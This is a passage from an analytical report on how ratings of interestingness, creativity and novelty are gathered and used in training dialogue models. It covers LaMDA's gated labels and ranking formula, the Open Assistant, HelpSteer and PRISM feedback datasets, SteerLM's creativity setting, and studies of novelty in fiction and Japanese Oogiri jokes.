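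The gates also could not stop errors that raters failed to notice. The instructions for these ratings told crowdworkers to use common sense rather than look things up. In one conversation that Thoppilan and colleagues describe, LaMDA's first draft said that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired Miró. A rater might find this surprising detail interesting, but it is very unlikely to be true. Miró's career began in 1918 and was over by the end of the 1960s, whereas Gascoigne did not have a solo exhibition until the early 1970s. LaMDA had a separate process for checking claims with a search tool, which replaced the remark with a supported one about Gascoigne's background in Japanese flower arrangement.

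### From ratings to replies

Google's researchers trained LaMDA to predict the ratings as well as to write replies. Each training example for predicting ratings consisted of a conversation, a marker, a response, the name of an attribute and a rating of 1 or 0. For instance, the response "not much" to "What's up?" was rated 1 for sensible and 0 for interesting. The training penalised only errors in predicting the rating.

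After this training, the system could estimate how interesting a new reply was by adding the attribute's name to the end of it and calculating the probability that a 1 would come next. This took little extra computation because the same model had written the reply and already processed the conversation.

The predictions had two uses, the more direct of which was to choose between replies. At each turn LaMDA generated several candidates and discarded any whose predicted safety was too low. It then ranked the rest by

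score = 3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

and gave the user the one with the highest score. Thoppilan and colleagues say only that the triple weight on sensibleness worked well for all their metrics, without comparing it with other weights.

The weight can easily decide the outcome. Suppose LaMDA has one lively candidate and one bland one:

| Candidate | P(sensible) | P(specific) | P(interesting) | Score with triple weight | Score with equal weights |
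|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lively | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 3.35 | 1.95 |
| Bland | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 3.39 | 1.43 |

The probabilities fall from left to right in each row because the labels are gated, so every interesting reply is also specific and every specific reply is also sensible. With Google's triple weight on sensibleness, the bland reply scores 0.04 higher than the lively one, even though it has only a 5% chance of being interesting. The lively reply scores higher if that weight is below about 2.86, and it wins easily when the weights are equal.

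The bland reply may be the right choice, because the lively one has a 30% chance of not making sense and a user might well prefer a dull reply to a confusing one. But the weight of 3 is the same in every conversation, whether the user wants a joke or directions to a hospital.

Because of the gates, sensibleness matters even more than the weight of 3 suggests. Let s be the chance that a reply is sensible, c the chance that a sensible reply is also specific, and i the chance that a specific reply is also interesting. Then P(specific) is s × c and P(interesting) is s × c × i, so the formula becomes

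score = s × (3 + c + c × i)

LaMDA's ranking protected users from nonsense much more strongly than from dull replies. A reply that certainly made no sense scored zero, just as a useless idea does under Simonton's formula for creativity. But a perfectly sensible reply that was neither specific nor interesting still got 3 out of a possible 5 points, whereas Simonton's formula gives zero to a useful idea with no novelty.

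The researchers also used the predictions to select data for further training. They scored 2.5 million turns of dialogue from LaMDA's original training data, kept the 800,000 that rated as safe, sensible, specific and interesting, and trained the model to produce responses like these. They did not use reinforcement learning for this. The ratings determined which existing text the model learned to imitate, and then influenced how its own responses were ranked.

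### Did the replies become more interesting?

Thoppilan and colleagues tested models with 2 billion, 8 billion and 137 billion parameters, before and after fine-tuning. Each model replied to the 1,477 short conversations Google had assembled to evaluate Meena, and five crowdworkers rated each reply. The percentages below come from the paper's appendix, except for those in the last column, which are interestingness divided by specificity. They show the share of specific replies that were interesting, assuming the raters used the same gates as before.

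| Model | Sensible | Specific | Interesting | Interesting, as a share of specific replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, before fine-tuning | 76.6% | 46.5% | 10.8% | 23% |
| 2B, after | 81.8% | 74.8% | 23.4% | 31% |
| 8B, before | 79.1% | 46.5% | 11.3% | 24% |
| 8B, after | 88.0% | 77.4% | 22.2% | 29% |
| 137B, before | 80.2% | 49.8% | 15.8% | 32% |
| 137B, after | 92.3% | 79.0% | 25.7% | 33% |

Interestingness rose by about 10 to 13 percentage points at every model size, far too much to be chance, with no loss of sensibleness. After fine-tuning, model size made little difference to interestingness. The 2B model did slightly better than the 8B model, but with this many replies a percentage can easily be off by 2 points in either direction.

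For the largest model, however, nearly all of the gain in interestingness came from more replies being rated specific. The share of its specific replies that were interesting was 32% before fine-tuning and 33% afterwards. If that share had not changed, the rise in specificity alone would have lifted interestingness from 15.8% to about 25.1%, close to the actual 25.7%. For the 2B model, the same calculation accounts for only about half of the gain. The largest model may still have become better at being interesting, because the replies that newly counted as specific may have been harder to make interesting. But the headline gain could come mostly from fewer generic replies, which Meena's specificity question already measured.

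Some of the gain may also come from no longer ranking replies by probability. Before fine-tuning, each model generated 16 candidates and the system picked one based on its probability and length. Ranking by probability favours typical replies, as the ocean example suggests. Fine-tuned LaMDA ranked candidates by their predicted ratings instead, but almost any sensible replacement for the old criterion might have made its replies less generic.

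Isolating the effect of the interestingness label would have required repeating the training without it, filtering the data and ranking the candidates only by safety, sensibleness and specificity. The researchers did not report such a test, so it is unknown how much of the 10-point gain at 137B required a separate question about interestingness, or whether that question reduced sensibleness. Together, filtering and ranking for quality and safety raised the largest model's interestingness score to 23.2%. A further stage, which taught the model to check facts with a search tool, added 2.5 points. That increase is small enough to be chance, but interesting facts may also have helped.

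The evaluation is also limited because it used the same questions as the training labels. It shows that LaMDA got better at producing replies that crowdworkers would mark as interesting, but not whether people talking to LaMDA found it more interesting over a long conversation, especially as the test conversations had at most three turns.

Thoppilan and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to write replies to a sample of the test conversations, with instructions to be interesting as well as sensible, specific and safe. The fine-tuned models scored higher than the crowdworkers on interestingness, though the paper shows the crowdworkers' score only in a chart. Thoppilan and colleagues warn that the crowdworkers may be a weak baseline, because they had little training and no incentive to write well, and it is hard to be very interesting for limited pay.

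*Reflect, Not Reflex* (Zhou, Cho and colleagues, 2022) supports this warning. Crowdworkers read a conversation and answered a question about it, such as what might have happened beforehand. Other crowdworkers then wrote replies based on those answers. On 300 conversations, raters judged the new replies 13% more interesting and 20% more specific than those in the original dataset, but 4% less sensible. The share that met all three criteria rose from 49% to 58%. Paid writers can evidently do better when the task gives them something to say, so outscoring LaMDA's crowdworkers does not show that a model is more interesting than people in general.

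### Later uses of the ratings

Other researchers used these questions mostly to evaluate chatbots rather than to train them, and some used only Meena's two-part score. *A Multilingual African Embedding for FAQ Chatbots* (2021) reports that three judges found 68% of a chatbot's answers sensible and 60% specific. *Building a Role Specified Open-Domain Dialogue System Leveraging Large-Scale Language Models* (2022) describes a similar evaluation in which five raters judged each reply and the majority decided, as in LaMDA's evaluation, but the raters were not asked about interestingness.

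*The economic trade-offs of large language models* (2023), a case study of customer support, kept most of LaMDA's questions and the gate on specificity but dropped interestingness as irrelevant to the setting. That is reasonable, since someone with a billing problem wants it solved. Separate ratings let a developer leave out one attribute for one application, which is impossible when raters have merged it into an overall label.

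Researchers who kept interestingness often changed what it meant. *Investigating Content Planning for Navigating Trade-offs in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue* (2024) replaced the yes-or-no labels with five-point scales and asked whether a response was likely to engage or appeal to the other person. The definition no longer mentioned unexpectedness. With scores rescaled to a maximum of 1, the systems with reported results for both attributes scored 0.84 to 0.85 for sensibleness and 0.70 to 0.74 for interestingness. Sensibleness had become too easy to achieve for its scores to distinguish the systems, but their interestingness scores still differed somewhat.

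Lee and colleagues had the people who chatted with a model rate its replies, instead of using outside raters. *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation* (2024) reused their questions, including one that asked people to mark responses that were "particularly interesting or boring". A single yes-or-no mark doesn't show which of the two a person meant.

Zhou and colleagues stayed closest to LaMDA, adopting its three criteria and its definition of interesting. Three raters judged each response and agreed fairly well, with a Fleiss' kappa (another measure that corrects for chance) of about 0.67. The researchers counted a response as high quality only if it met all three criteria, a rule that excludes striking nonsense even without gates. If raters answer all three questions for every response, a developer can apply this rule when combining the scores and still keep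 the original judgments.

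## Creativity as an attribute in general-purpose feedback datasets

LaMDA's raters judged conversation, but developers of general-purpose assistants need feedback on all kinds of requests, from spreadsheet formulas to bedtime stories. Since 2023, several research groups have published large datasets that score responses on more than one attribute. Two, Open Assistant and PRISM, include a scale for creativity. The HelpSteer series, UltraFeedback and Fine-Grained RLHF do not, so originality can affect their scores only through some other attribute, such as helpfulness.

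### What the datasets record

Open Assistant was a volunteer project to build a freely available assistant. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes how more than 13,500 volunteers wrote prompts, answered them in the role of the assistant, ranked one another's answers and scored messages on five-point scales. One scale runs from "Ordinary" to "Creative". For answers, the guidelines explain this as the difference between a straightforward reply and one with "a unique approach to a problem". This wording is close to originality, because a unique approach need not be good. Humor has its own scale, so a volunteer could mark a familiar joke as funny without calling it creative. By contrast, LaMDA's raters had a single label for witty and unexpected replies.

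Volunteers rated prompts on the same creativity scale as answers, but by different criteria: how unlikely anyone was to ask the question, whether it called for creative thinking, and whether it included a lot of context. A long, detailed request for tax advice could score well on the last of these. Anyone using the scores should therefore keep prompts and answers separate. The quality scale measured how well a message followed the project's guidelines, with accuracy and helpfulness first. Kilcher and colleagues trained their reward models on the rankings rather than the attribute scores, which they stored for later use.

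For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) paid 1,500 people born in 75 countries to chat with 21 language models and rate the replies with sliders. On one slider, participants rated whether a reply "was creative and inspiring". This combines two properties, since a pep talk can inspire people without containing a new idea.

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 instead of human raters to score about 256,000 responses from 1 to 5 on following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It then averaged the four scores to get one reward per response. None of the four measures originality, so an unexpected plot twist raises the average only if the user asked for one or GPT-4 treats it as part of being helpful.

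Fine-Grained RLHF (Zeqiu Wu and colleagues, 2023) is narrower. According to Wang and colleagues, it deals with long answers to questions and stresses relevance, factuality and completeness. Leaving out originality makes sense there, because someone with a factual question mostly wants the right answer.

Zhilin Wang and other researchers at Nvidia built the HelpSteer series. In the original HelpSteer, one rater scored each response on five attributes. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) kept the attributes but used at least three raters per response. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) published comparisons of two responses instead. Its raters first scored each response on much the same five attributes, then chose a winner and explained the choice in a sentence or two.

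| Dataset | Who judges | Scale | Attributes | Originality field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Assistant (2023) | Volunteers | Five points | Quality, creativity, humor, politeness, harmlessness | Yes, "Ordinary" to "Creative" |
| HelpSteer (2023) | About 200 US contractors | 0 to 4 | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity | No |
| UltraFeedback (2023) | GPT-4 | 1 to 5 | Instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness | No |
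| PRISM (2024) | 1,500 paid participants | Sliders, 1 to 100 | Values, fluency, factuality, safety, diversity of viewpoints, creativity, helpfulness | Partly, "creative and inspiring" |
| HelpSteer2 (2024) | About 1,000 US contractors | 0 to 4 | Same five as HelpSteer | No |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | Over 6,400 contractors in 77 countries and regions | −3 to 3, no tie | Overall preference | No |

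Separate scores can be useful even when originality is not among them. Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on the average of GPT-4's four scores and another on a single overall score, adding the same data to both. On OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons, the first model agreed with human choices 65.2% of the time and the second 62.0%. On three other datasets, they differed by one percentage point or less. The larger gap on WebGPT may have another cause, because GPT-4 saw four responses side by side when giving the separate scores but only one at a time when giving the overall score.

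### Reading the correlations

The HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 papers report how strongly each attribute correlates with an overall score, which is helpfulness in Nvidia's datasets and quality in Open Assistant.

| Attribute | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 | Open Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | – |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | – |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | – |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | – |
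| Creativity | – | – | 0.34 |
| Humor | – | – | −0.10 |

In HelpSteer2, correctness and helpfulness are almost the same measurement, perhaps partly because of the halo effect. Creativity in Open Assistant shares only about 12% of its variation with quality (0.34 squared). That may be because volunteers kept the two apart, but random errors also weaken the correlation between two sets of scores:

measured correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of creativity scores × reliability of quality scores)

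Reliability ranges from 0 (only random error) to 1 (no random error). The formula assumes that the errors in the two scores are unrelated.

HelpSteer2 illustrates how unreliable such scores can be. Early in the project, agreement between its trained and paid raters was 0.47 for helpfulness, 0.29 for complexity and 0.17 for coherence (weighted Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance). Open Assistant's volunteers might have agreed about quality as much as these raters did about helpfulness, and about creativity as much as they did about complexity. If so, and if agreement is a rough estimate of reliability, a measured correlation of 0.34 would imply a true correlation above 0.9 if each score came from one volunteer, or about 0.54 if each score averaged three. The true correlation could also be lower than either estimate, because volunteers who scored both attributes in the same generous mood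 would have raised the measured correlation.

Open Assistant's creativity scores may be quite noisy. In the HelpSteer3 paper, Wang and colleagues rate the dataset's quality as poor and blame limited checks on the volunteers' work. When Kilcher and colleagues surveyed 270 contributors, about 41% agreed that the tasks were repetitive. A small number of very active users also supplied much of the data, so the creativity scores may partly reflect their tastes.

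The correlation between correctness and helpfulness rose from 0.85 in HelpSteer to 0.94 in HelpSteer2, even though the attributes were the same. Wang and colleagues think this is because newer models nearly always write coherently, so a response's helpfulness depends mainly on its factual accuracy. But for HelpSteer2 they also added raters, clarified the guidelines and discarded about half of all annotations, which could have raised the correlation by reducing noise. The wider spread of scores in HelpSteer2 would raise it too, since the standard deviation of helpfulness was 1.27 rather than 0.98.

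The overall correlation between creativity and quality also depends on the mix of prompts. For a request to convert miles to kilometres, a creativity score has little to do with how good the answer is. Suppose that creativity and quality correlate at 0.85 for the 40% of prompts that call for imagination and not at all for the other 60%. If the scores have the same average and spread in both groups, the overall correlation is 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.34. Despite this lower figure, volunteers would be treating creativity and quality as nearly the same thing on the imaginative prompts, where a developer most needs to tell them apart.

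Creativity and quality could also be positively correlated across a dataset even if they are unrelated among answers to the same prompt. An enjoyable prompt may inspire volunteers to write more careful and more imaginative answers than a dull one does. Correlating the scores of answers to the same prompt, separately for stories, brainstorming and factual questions, would be more informative, as would reporting how well volunteers agreed about creativity. Preference training also compares responses to the same prompt, so differences between prompts are of little use to it.

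### HelpSteer's case against a creativity scale

Wang and colleagues decided not to include Open Assistant's creativity and humor scales in HelpSteer. They argued that creativity can make a story more useful but doesn't help with text classification and could be harmful in a formal business setting. They also took the low correlations in Open Assistant as a sign that creativity and humor are not essential to helpfulness. They instead prioritized the problems seen in models trained on Open Assistant, which had made factual errors, given rambling or oversimplified answers, and done poorly at summarizing, rewriting and extracting information from a given text.

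The argument about classification is sound, but brainstorming and general writing each made up roughly 10% of HelpSteer's prompts. Suppose a brainstorming prompt asks for ten science-fair projects. One response lists a baking-soda volcano, a potato battery and eight other familiar projects. Another lists ten workable projects that would surprise the judges. Both are accurate, complete and easy to follow, so both could get 4 out of 4 for correctness and coherence. A rater might give the second list a higher helpfulness score, but the score wouldn't show that originality was the reason.

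Stories have a similar problem. Under coherence, the HelpSteer guidelines say that a story needs a consistent style and must not be challenging to follow to get a top score. Those are reasonable standards for most fiction, but a predictable story can meet them at least as easily as an original one, and a story that deliberately changes narrator halfway through might lose a point.

Creativity's low correlation with quality is an even weaker reason to leave it out. The correlation is 0.34 in Open Assistant, which is higher than the correlations of complexity and verbosity with helpfulness in HelpSteer (0.24 and 0.26), yet Wang and colleagues included both of those attributes. The comparison is inexact because the raters and prompts differ. In any case, if raters can score an attribute reliably, a low correlation means that it adds information the overall score lacks. Correctness, by contrast,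 has a correlation of 0.94 with helpfulness in HelpSteer2 and so adds little information.

HelpSteer's own regression also leaves the question open. Correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity together explain 73% of the variation in helpfulness, and the other 27% comes from noise and everything else. Originality could matter a great deal for some prompts and still be hard to detect within that 27%. For example, if it explained 20% of the variation for brainstorming and general writing, and none for other prompts, it would explain only about 4% overall.

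A drawback of a creativity scale is that raters would spend time scoring thousands of responses to tasks such as extracting phone numbers, and those scores would be mostly noise. Asking about creativity only for suitable prompts would avoid this, as would PRISM's option to mark an attribute as not applicable. Without such an option, a score of 0 can mean either that the answer is uncreative or that the prompt didn't call for creativity.

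The case for leaving creativity out also weakened as the series moved away from business tasks. Many prompts in the original HelpSteer included documents for the model to summarise or search, while more than 95% of HelpSteer2's prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where people posted their conversations with ChatGPT. Many people use chatbots for creative writing, and 31% of respondents to PRISM's survey said they had done so. Yet Wang and colleagues kept the same five attributes, including coherence, on which the average response now scored 3.64 out of 4.

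### How filtering can remove differences of taste

In the introduction to HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues use the example of an engaging story to explain why training still needs human feedback. A story's creativity, pace and plot are hard to verify, but their guidelines have no scale for any of the three. A rater who preferred a story for its originality could say so only in the written explanation, so a developer who wanted that information would have to search more than 40,000 samples for it.

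The procedure for handling disagreement may remove still more of it. Three to five people compared each pair, and the researchers kept the three scores that agreed best. For example, if three raters prefer a conventional story, with scores of −3, −2 and −2, and two prefer a strange one, with scores of 2 and 3, the average of all five scores is −0.4, which rounds to a tie. The three closest scores average −2.3, so the dataset records the conventional story as clearly better and excludes the scores of the two people who preferred the strange one.

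If even the three closest scores differed by more than two points, the researchers discarded the pair. They took such disagreement as a sign that the task was too subjective or that raters had missed something important. For HelpSteer2, a similar rule based on helpfulness scores removed about 10% of the samples.

These filters make sense for factual questions, where disagreement often means that someone missed an error. They also helped produce very high agreement in HelpSteer3-Preference, with a weighted kappa of 0.89. But people can disagree about an unusual story without anyone making a mistake, and Wang and colleagues acknowledged in the HelpSteer2 paper that some disagreement comes from personal preference. If original responses divide raters more than conventional ones, the filters will remove them more often. Researchers could test this by scoring the discarded and retained samples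 for originality and comparing the results.

Raters also had to skip some fiction. The HelpSteer3 guidelines exclude requests for unsafe content even when the user says it is for a novel, and give the example of a hero who must build a bomb to escape from prison. They also exclude prompts that need a reply of more than 2,000 words. There are good practical reasons for both rules, but they leave the dataset with less evidence about crime fiction and longer stories.

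### Creativity and choice in PRISM

PRISM comes closer than the HelpSteer series to showing whether creativity affects which response people prefer. Each participant wrote a prompt, received replies from up to four models and rated every reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation continued with the highest-rated model. Afterwards, the participant rated that model's first reply on each of the seven attributes, including creativity, and then rated how important each attribute had been in choosing that reply over the others.

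The favourite replies averaged 63.7 for creativity and 81.5 for helpfulness. As a reason for choosing a reply, creativity averaged 62.1, the lowest of the seven attributes, and helpfulness averaged 82.5. These averages exclude cases that participants marked as not applicable, so the low figures for creativity do not come from people scoring it where they thought it irrelevant. Performance ratings also varied more for creativity, with a standard deviation of 26.1, compared with 21.9 for helpfulness.

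The low scores may have a lot to do with how the conversations were set up. Kirk and colleagues wanted to study disagreement about values, so they asked participants to hold about two thirds of their conversations on something controversial or personally important. They also instructed the models to answer in 50 words or fewer. A 50-word answer about abortion or immigration leaves little room for creativity, and many people would not want it there, so the averages are a poor guide to what people want from a short story.

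PRISM's ratings also can't show whether creative replies were more likely to win, because participants rated creativity only for their favourite. If a creative reply lost because it contained an error, PRISM would record its low overall rating but not how creative it was. LaMDA's gated questions similarly lost information about flawed but original replies. To estimate how much creativity affects choice, researchers would also need creativity ratings for the losing replies.

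Kirk and colleagues report that participants who rated their favourite replies as more creative also tended to say that creativity had mattered more in choosing them. The link was strong for creativity and much weaker for safety, perhaps because a creative reply stands out from other replies while a safe one usually doesn't. But the correlation uses each person's average across conversations, so it may partly reflect how people use the sliders, since someone who drags every slider far to the right will score high on both measures. It also relies on people's own explanations of their choices, given after the conversation had ended.

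Before the conversations, participants rated how important each attribute was in general. Most agreed that factuality, fluency and helpfulness were important, with averages of 86 to 89 out of 100, but they disagreed much more about creativity and other subjective attributes. These general ratings correlated only weakly with the ratings they later gave to actual replies, so a developer who uses a survey to decide how important creativity is could get a different answer from one who watches people use a model.

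### SteerLM and its creativity setting

HelpSteer has no creativity scores, but Wang and colleagues used Open Assistant's when they trained a model on the new dataset. They used SteerLM, a method Nvidia researchers introduced earlier in 2023, which keeps attributes separate rather than combining them into one reward. The model learns what responses with different scores look like, and the developer or user chooses the scores later.

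1. **Predict attributes.** The researchers trained a version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters to predict nine scores for a response. Five were HelpSteer's attributes, and the others were quality, creativity, humor and toxicity from Open Assistant, all on a scale from 0 to 4.
2. **Label the data.** This predictor then scored the responses in Open Assistant on all nine attributes, including ones that the volunteers had never rated, such as correctness.
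3. **Train on the labelled responses.** A larger Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, learned to write each response when given both the prompt and the scores.
4. **Choose the values at use.** For a new prompt, someone sets the nine scores, and the model writes a response to match.

In the original method, the tuned model also wrote new responses, which the predictor scored for a further round of training. Wang and colleagues dropped this stage because it brought little improvement.

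Step 3 is ordinary supervised fine-tuning with extra information in the input. It minimises

−log π(y | x, v)

where x is the prompt, y is the response and v is the list of scores. Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, adapted SteerLM for harmlessness and helpfulness by writing the scores as a string of numbers for the model to read. No response counts as rejected in this kind of training. A dull story with a creativity score of 0 is a good example of what 0 means, and the model learns from it as well as from an inventive story with a score of 4.

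SteerLM therefore lets a developer set the level of originality after training. The same model could run with creativity at 4 for a birthday poem and at 0 for a contract. A fixed reward, such as the average of UltraFeedback's four scores, doesn't allow this.

By default, Wang and colleagues set creativity, humor and toxicity to 0 and everything else to 4, except when testing other settings. Open Assistant's responses averaged 1.58 for creativity with a standard deviation of 1.06, so a setting of 0 steers the model toward responses about 1.5 standard deviations less creative than average. A developer who wanted to leave creativity alone could remove that score from the training, or set it to a typical value for the kind of prompt. The default suits a summary of a contract, but it steers stories toward the "Ordinary" end of the scale, even when the user wants something surprising.

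Raising creativity to 4 might not work well either. That value is more than two standard deviations above the average, so the model would have been trained on few examples of it. There may be even fewer after step 2, because a predictor trained on noisy scores tends to predict values near the average. Responses with top scores for both creativity and correctness would be rarer still, so the model would have to extrapolate to produce one.

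The published results do not show how much setting creativity to 0 by default reduces originality. With that setting, the SteerLM model averaged 7.54 out of 10 on MT Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions with answers marked by GPT-4, while the same model trained without attribute scores averaged 6.29. The SteerLM model also did much better than Meta's Llama 2 Chat at roleplay, so it could evidently still give good imaginative answers. But GPT-4 gave overall marks, and a fluent, predictable answer can get a high mark.

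Wang and colleagues demonstrated steering with verbosity and complexity. Turning up verbosity raised the average response length from 422 to 1,125 characters, while turning up complexity raised the reading level only from about grade 8.5 to 9.1. The model evidently followed some settings more closely than others, so these two results don't show how it would respond to creativity. In a separate test, the researchers removed all four Open Assistant attributes from the training, and the MT Bench score fell from 7.54 to 7.36. Removing HelpSteer's five attributes instead lowered it to 6.90. Open Assistant's scores may have helped a little, but the test removed creativity together with quality, humor and toxicity, so it doesn't show how much creativity contributed.

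## Separate novelty ratings for stories, jokes and research ideas

Originality matters little for most requests in general-purpose datasets. Several research groups have built rating schemes for fiction, comedy and research, where it matters a great deal. Their data can help show whether people prefer the responses they consider original, which depends on the task. Some of the schemes cannot be used for this because of how they collect the overall score.

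### Rare wording and creative prose

Software can estimate one kind of originality in prose without raters, by checking how rarely a string of words occurs in a huge collection of text. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared this measure with the judgments of 26 professional writers recruited through leading American writing programmes and a freelancing site.

The writers read 50 passages of about 400 words from fiction in the *New Yorker* and 50 by two open models, OLMo and OLMo-2, which worked from one-sentence summaries of the same stories. The researchers split each passage into short expressions and highlighted about half of them, favouring those with rare word sequences. Three writers answered three yes-or-no questions about each highlighted expression:

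- **Sensicality:** Does it make sense on its own? "From it cloud on East Tenth Street" does not, whatever the context.
- **Pragmaticality:** Does it make sense and flow naturally in this passage? An expression fails if it contradicts an earlier sentence or sounds awkward.
- **Novelty:** Is it unusual, surprising or original, given the context?

An expression counted as creative if a writer answered yes to all three questions. Writers also had to explain every yes on novelty, and the instructions warned them that a merely "strong" expression didn't qualify. Quality still influences the novelty judgments to some extent, because the instructions give a "powerful metaphor" and an "insightful literary technique" as examples of novelty, and "powerful" and "insightful" describe quality.

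To measure rarity, the researchers took each word in an expression, found the longest run of preceding words that occurs in the model's training data, and counted how often the word follows that run. This gives a probability P for each of the N words, which they combined into

perplexity = (P₁ × P₂ × … × P_N)^(−1/N)

Rarer wording has a higher perplexity, and an increase of one standard deviation in log perplexity roughly doubled the odds that a writer would judge an expression creative. Yet about 91% of the judgments on the rarest quarter of expressions were not "creative". That figure partly reflects a low base rate, since writers marked only about 7% of all the highlighted expressions as novel.

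In the other direction, about a quarter of the creative expressions were less rare than average, including "that's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers". Each word follows predictably from the last, but one writer found the metaphor vivid and ominous in its context. In a smaller follow-up, Saakyan and colleagues tested GPT-5, which wrote of blessings said "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". This wording is very rare, but a writer marked it as non-pragmatic. The instructions included praise for a similar image, of tables that seem heavier since a woman walked in, so the writers evidently did not object to personified furniture in itself.

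In the open models' passages, rarer wording was less likely to fit the context. For OLMo-2, an increase of one standard deviation in rarity lowered by nearly 40% the odds that the wording was judged pragmatic. The human passages showed no such effect. A trade-off between originality and quality can therefore be specific to a writer or model, and rating the two separately can show whether it is.

The writers' novelty ratings are less reliable than the reported agreement suggests. Saakyan and colleagues report a kappa of 0.78 for novelty, using a version that assumes raters guessing at random would say yes half the time. Two writers who each marked a random 7% of expressions as novel would score about 0.74. Writers can therefore score high by agreeing that most expressions are ordinary, even if they disagree about which ones are original.

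### What expert and crowd preferences show

The 26 writers did not say which passages they preferred. To connect the ratings with preference, Saakyan and colleagues had GPT-5 count the novel and non-pragmatic expressions in two existing sets of 450 comparisons, and divided the counts by passage length. The results below are therefore based on GPT-5's version of the two ratings, not the writers'. Each figure shows how a passage's odds of being preferred change when its lead in that kind of expression grows by one standard deviation.

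| Who chose | What they compared | More novel expressions | More non-pragmatic expressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert writers | A trained writer's imitation of a famous author and a model's | × 1.88 (p = 0.014) | × 0.95 (p = 0.83) |
| Crowd on LMArena, a public chatbot comparison site | Texts by two language models | × 1.24 (p = 0.054) | × 0.77 (p = 0.020) |

The data are too thin to show that experts reward originality while the public mainly punishes awkwardness. On the log-odds scale of the regressions, the novelty effect is 0.63 for experts and 0.21 for the public, and the gap of 0.42 has a standard error of about 0.28, so it could easily be chance. The two groups also read different texts. Every expert comparison paired a human-written text with a machine-written one, so GPT-5's novelty count may partly have reflected which text was human-written, and experts could have preferred that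 text for other reasons. GPT-5 was also poor at finding the expressions that writers considered non-pragmatic, which could explain why its count of them did not predict the experts' choices.

The positive link between novelty and expert preference still suggests that typicality bias is not universal, and that developers who want original fiction should be careful about whose preferences they use to train the reward model.

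### Stories with a single preference

Larger story datasets usually record only which of two stories people preferred. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) contains 43,827 pairs from Reddit for training and 2,480 for testing. Reward models trained on these pairs agreed with human preferences 78% of the time, compared with 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best language-model judge without this training. People's overall taste in stories is therefore fairly predictable, but overall preferences don't show whether a story won for its originality.

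Cost is a good reason to collect only one preference per pair. Saakyan and colleagues paid each writer about $100 to read ten short passages, and three writers read each passage, so each passage cost about $30. At that rate, close reading of both stories in every LitBench training pair would cost about $2.6 million, assuming the stories are all different and no longer than the passages.

A cheaper plan is to collect overall preferences for everything and separate ratings for a small sample, then check what the reward model has learned. Saakyan and colleagues ran this kind of check on an existing reward model, trained to score an expert's edit of a machine-written text above the original. Each additional point in a passage's score was associated with 30% higher odds that an expression in it was creative and 33% higher odds that an expression was pragmatic. Because the score rises with both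 properties, it doesn't show which of them a passage has. MuCE, the dataset Ismayilzada and colleagues used in their training experiments, contains ratings of creativity itself.

### Funny, novel and relatable

The difference between novelty and success is easy to see in jokes. In Oogiri, a Japanese comedy game, players reply to a topic with a punchline. One topic is a taxi driver who has achieved enlightenment, and in one answer the driver offers to make the traffic jam "disappear". *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (Sakabe, Kim and colleagues, 2025) collected eight kinds of answer to each of 200 topics. Four Japanese speakers rated every answer from 0 to 4 on novelty, clarity, relevance, intelligence, empathy and overall funniness.

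Their novelty scale runs from something anyone could think of to a perspective that others would not think of, so raters have to compare an answer with what other people would say. "Empathy" means how relatable the answer is, and the researchers call it "relatability" in their English version of the rating prompt.

| Type of answer | Novelty | Relevance | Empathy | Funniness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
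| Human, most votes online | 2.63 | 3.05 | 2.62 | 2.56 |
| Human, average votes | 2.32 | 2.65 | 2.10 | 1.91 |
| Human, fewest votes | 2.14 | 2.26 | 1.51 | 1.23 |
| Popular answer to a different topic | 2.38 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Serious answer by GPT-4.1 | 1.37 | 3.06 | 2.02 | 0.98 |
| Joke by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.28 | 2.83 | 2.05 | 1.80 |

The fourth and fifth rows are the most useful for studying originality. Raters found answers borrowed from another topic slightly more novel than the average human joke, but hardly anyone found them funny. GPT-4.1's serious answers were as relevant as the best jokes and nearly as unfunny as the borrowed answers. If raters had scored only funniness, the two failures would have looked much alike, even though they need quite different fixes.

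For people, empathy was the scale most strongly correlated with funniness. The borrowed answers probably strengthen that correlation, since they are novel, unrelatable and unfunny by design, but the human jokes show the same pattern without them. Empathy is 1.11 points higher for the jokes with the most votes than for those with the fewest, while novelty is 0.49 points higher, the smallest difference on any scale.

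In GPT-4.1's ratings of the same answers, novelty was the scale most strongly correlated with funniness, as it was for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-4.1 gave the borrowed answers 2.41 for funniness, only slightly below the 2.64 it gave the most popular human jokes. A model trained with GPT-4.1's funniness scores as its reward might therefore produce jokes that are surprising but have little to do with the topic.

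Sakabe and colleagues told raters that overall funniness should integrate all the dimensions, and the same person rated an answer on all six scales. These correlations are therefore not independent evidence about what makes people laugh, and some of the link between empathy and funniness may come from raters following that instruction. The instruction can't explain why the scale that mattered most differed between people and GPT-4.1, because both received the same instructions.

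### Research ideas before and after the experiment

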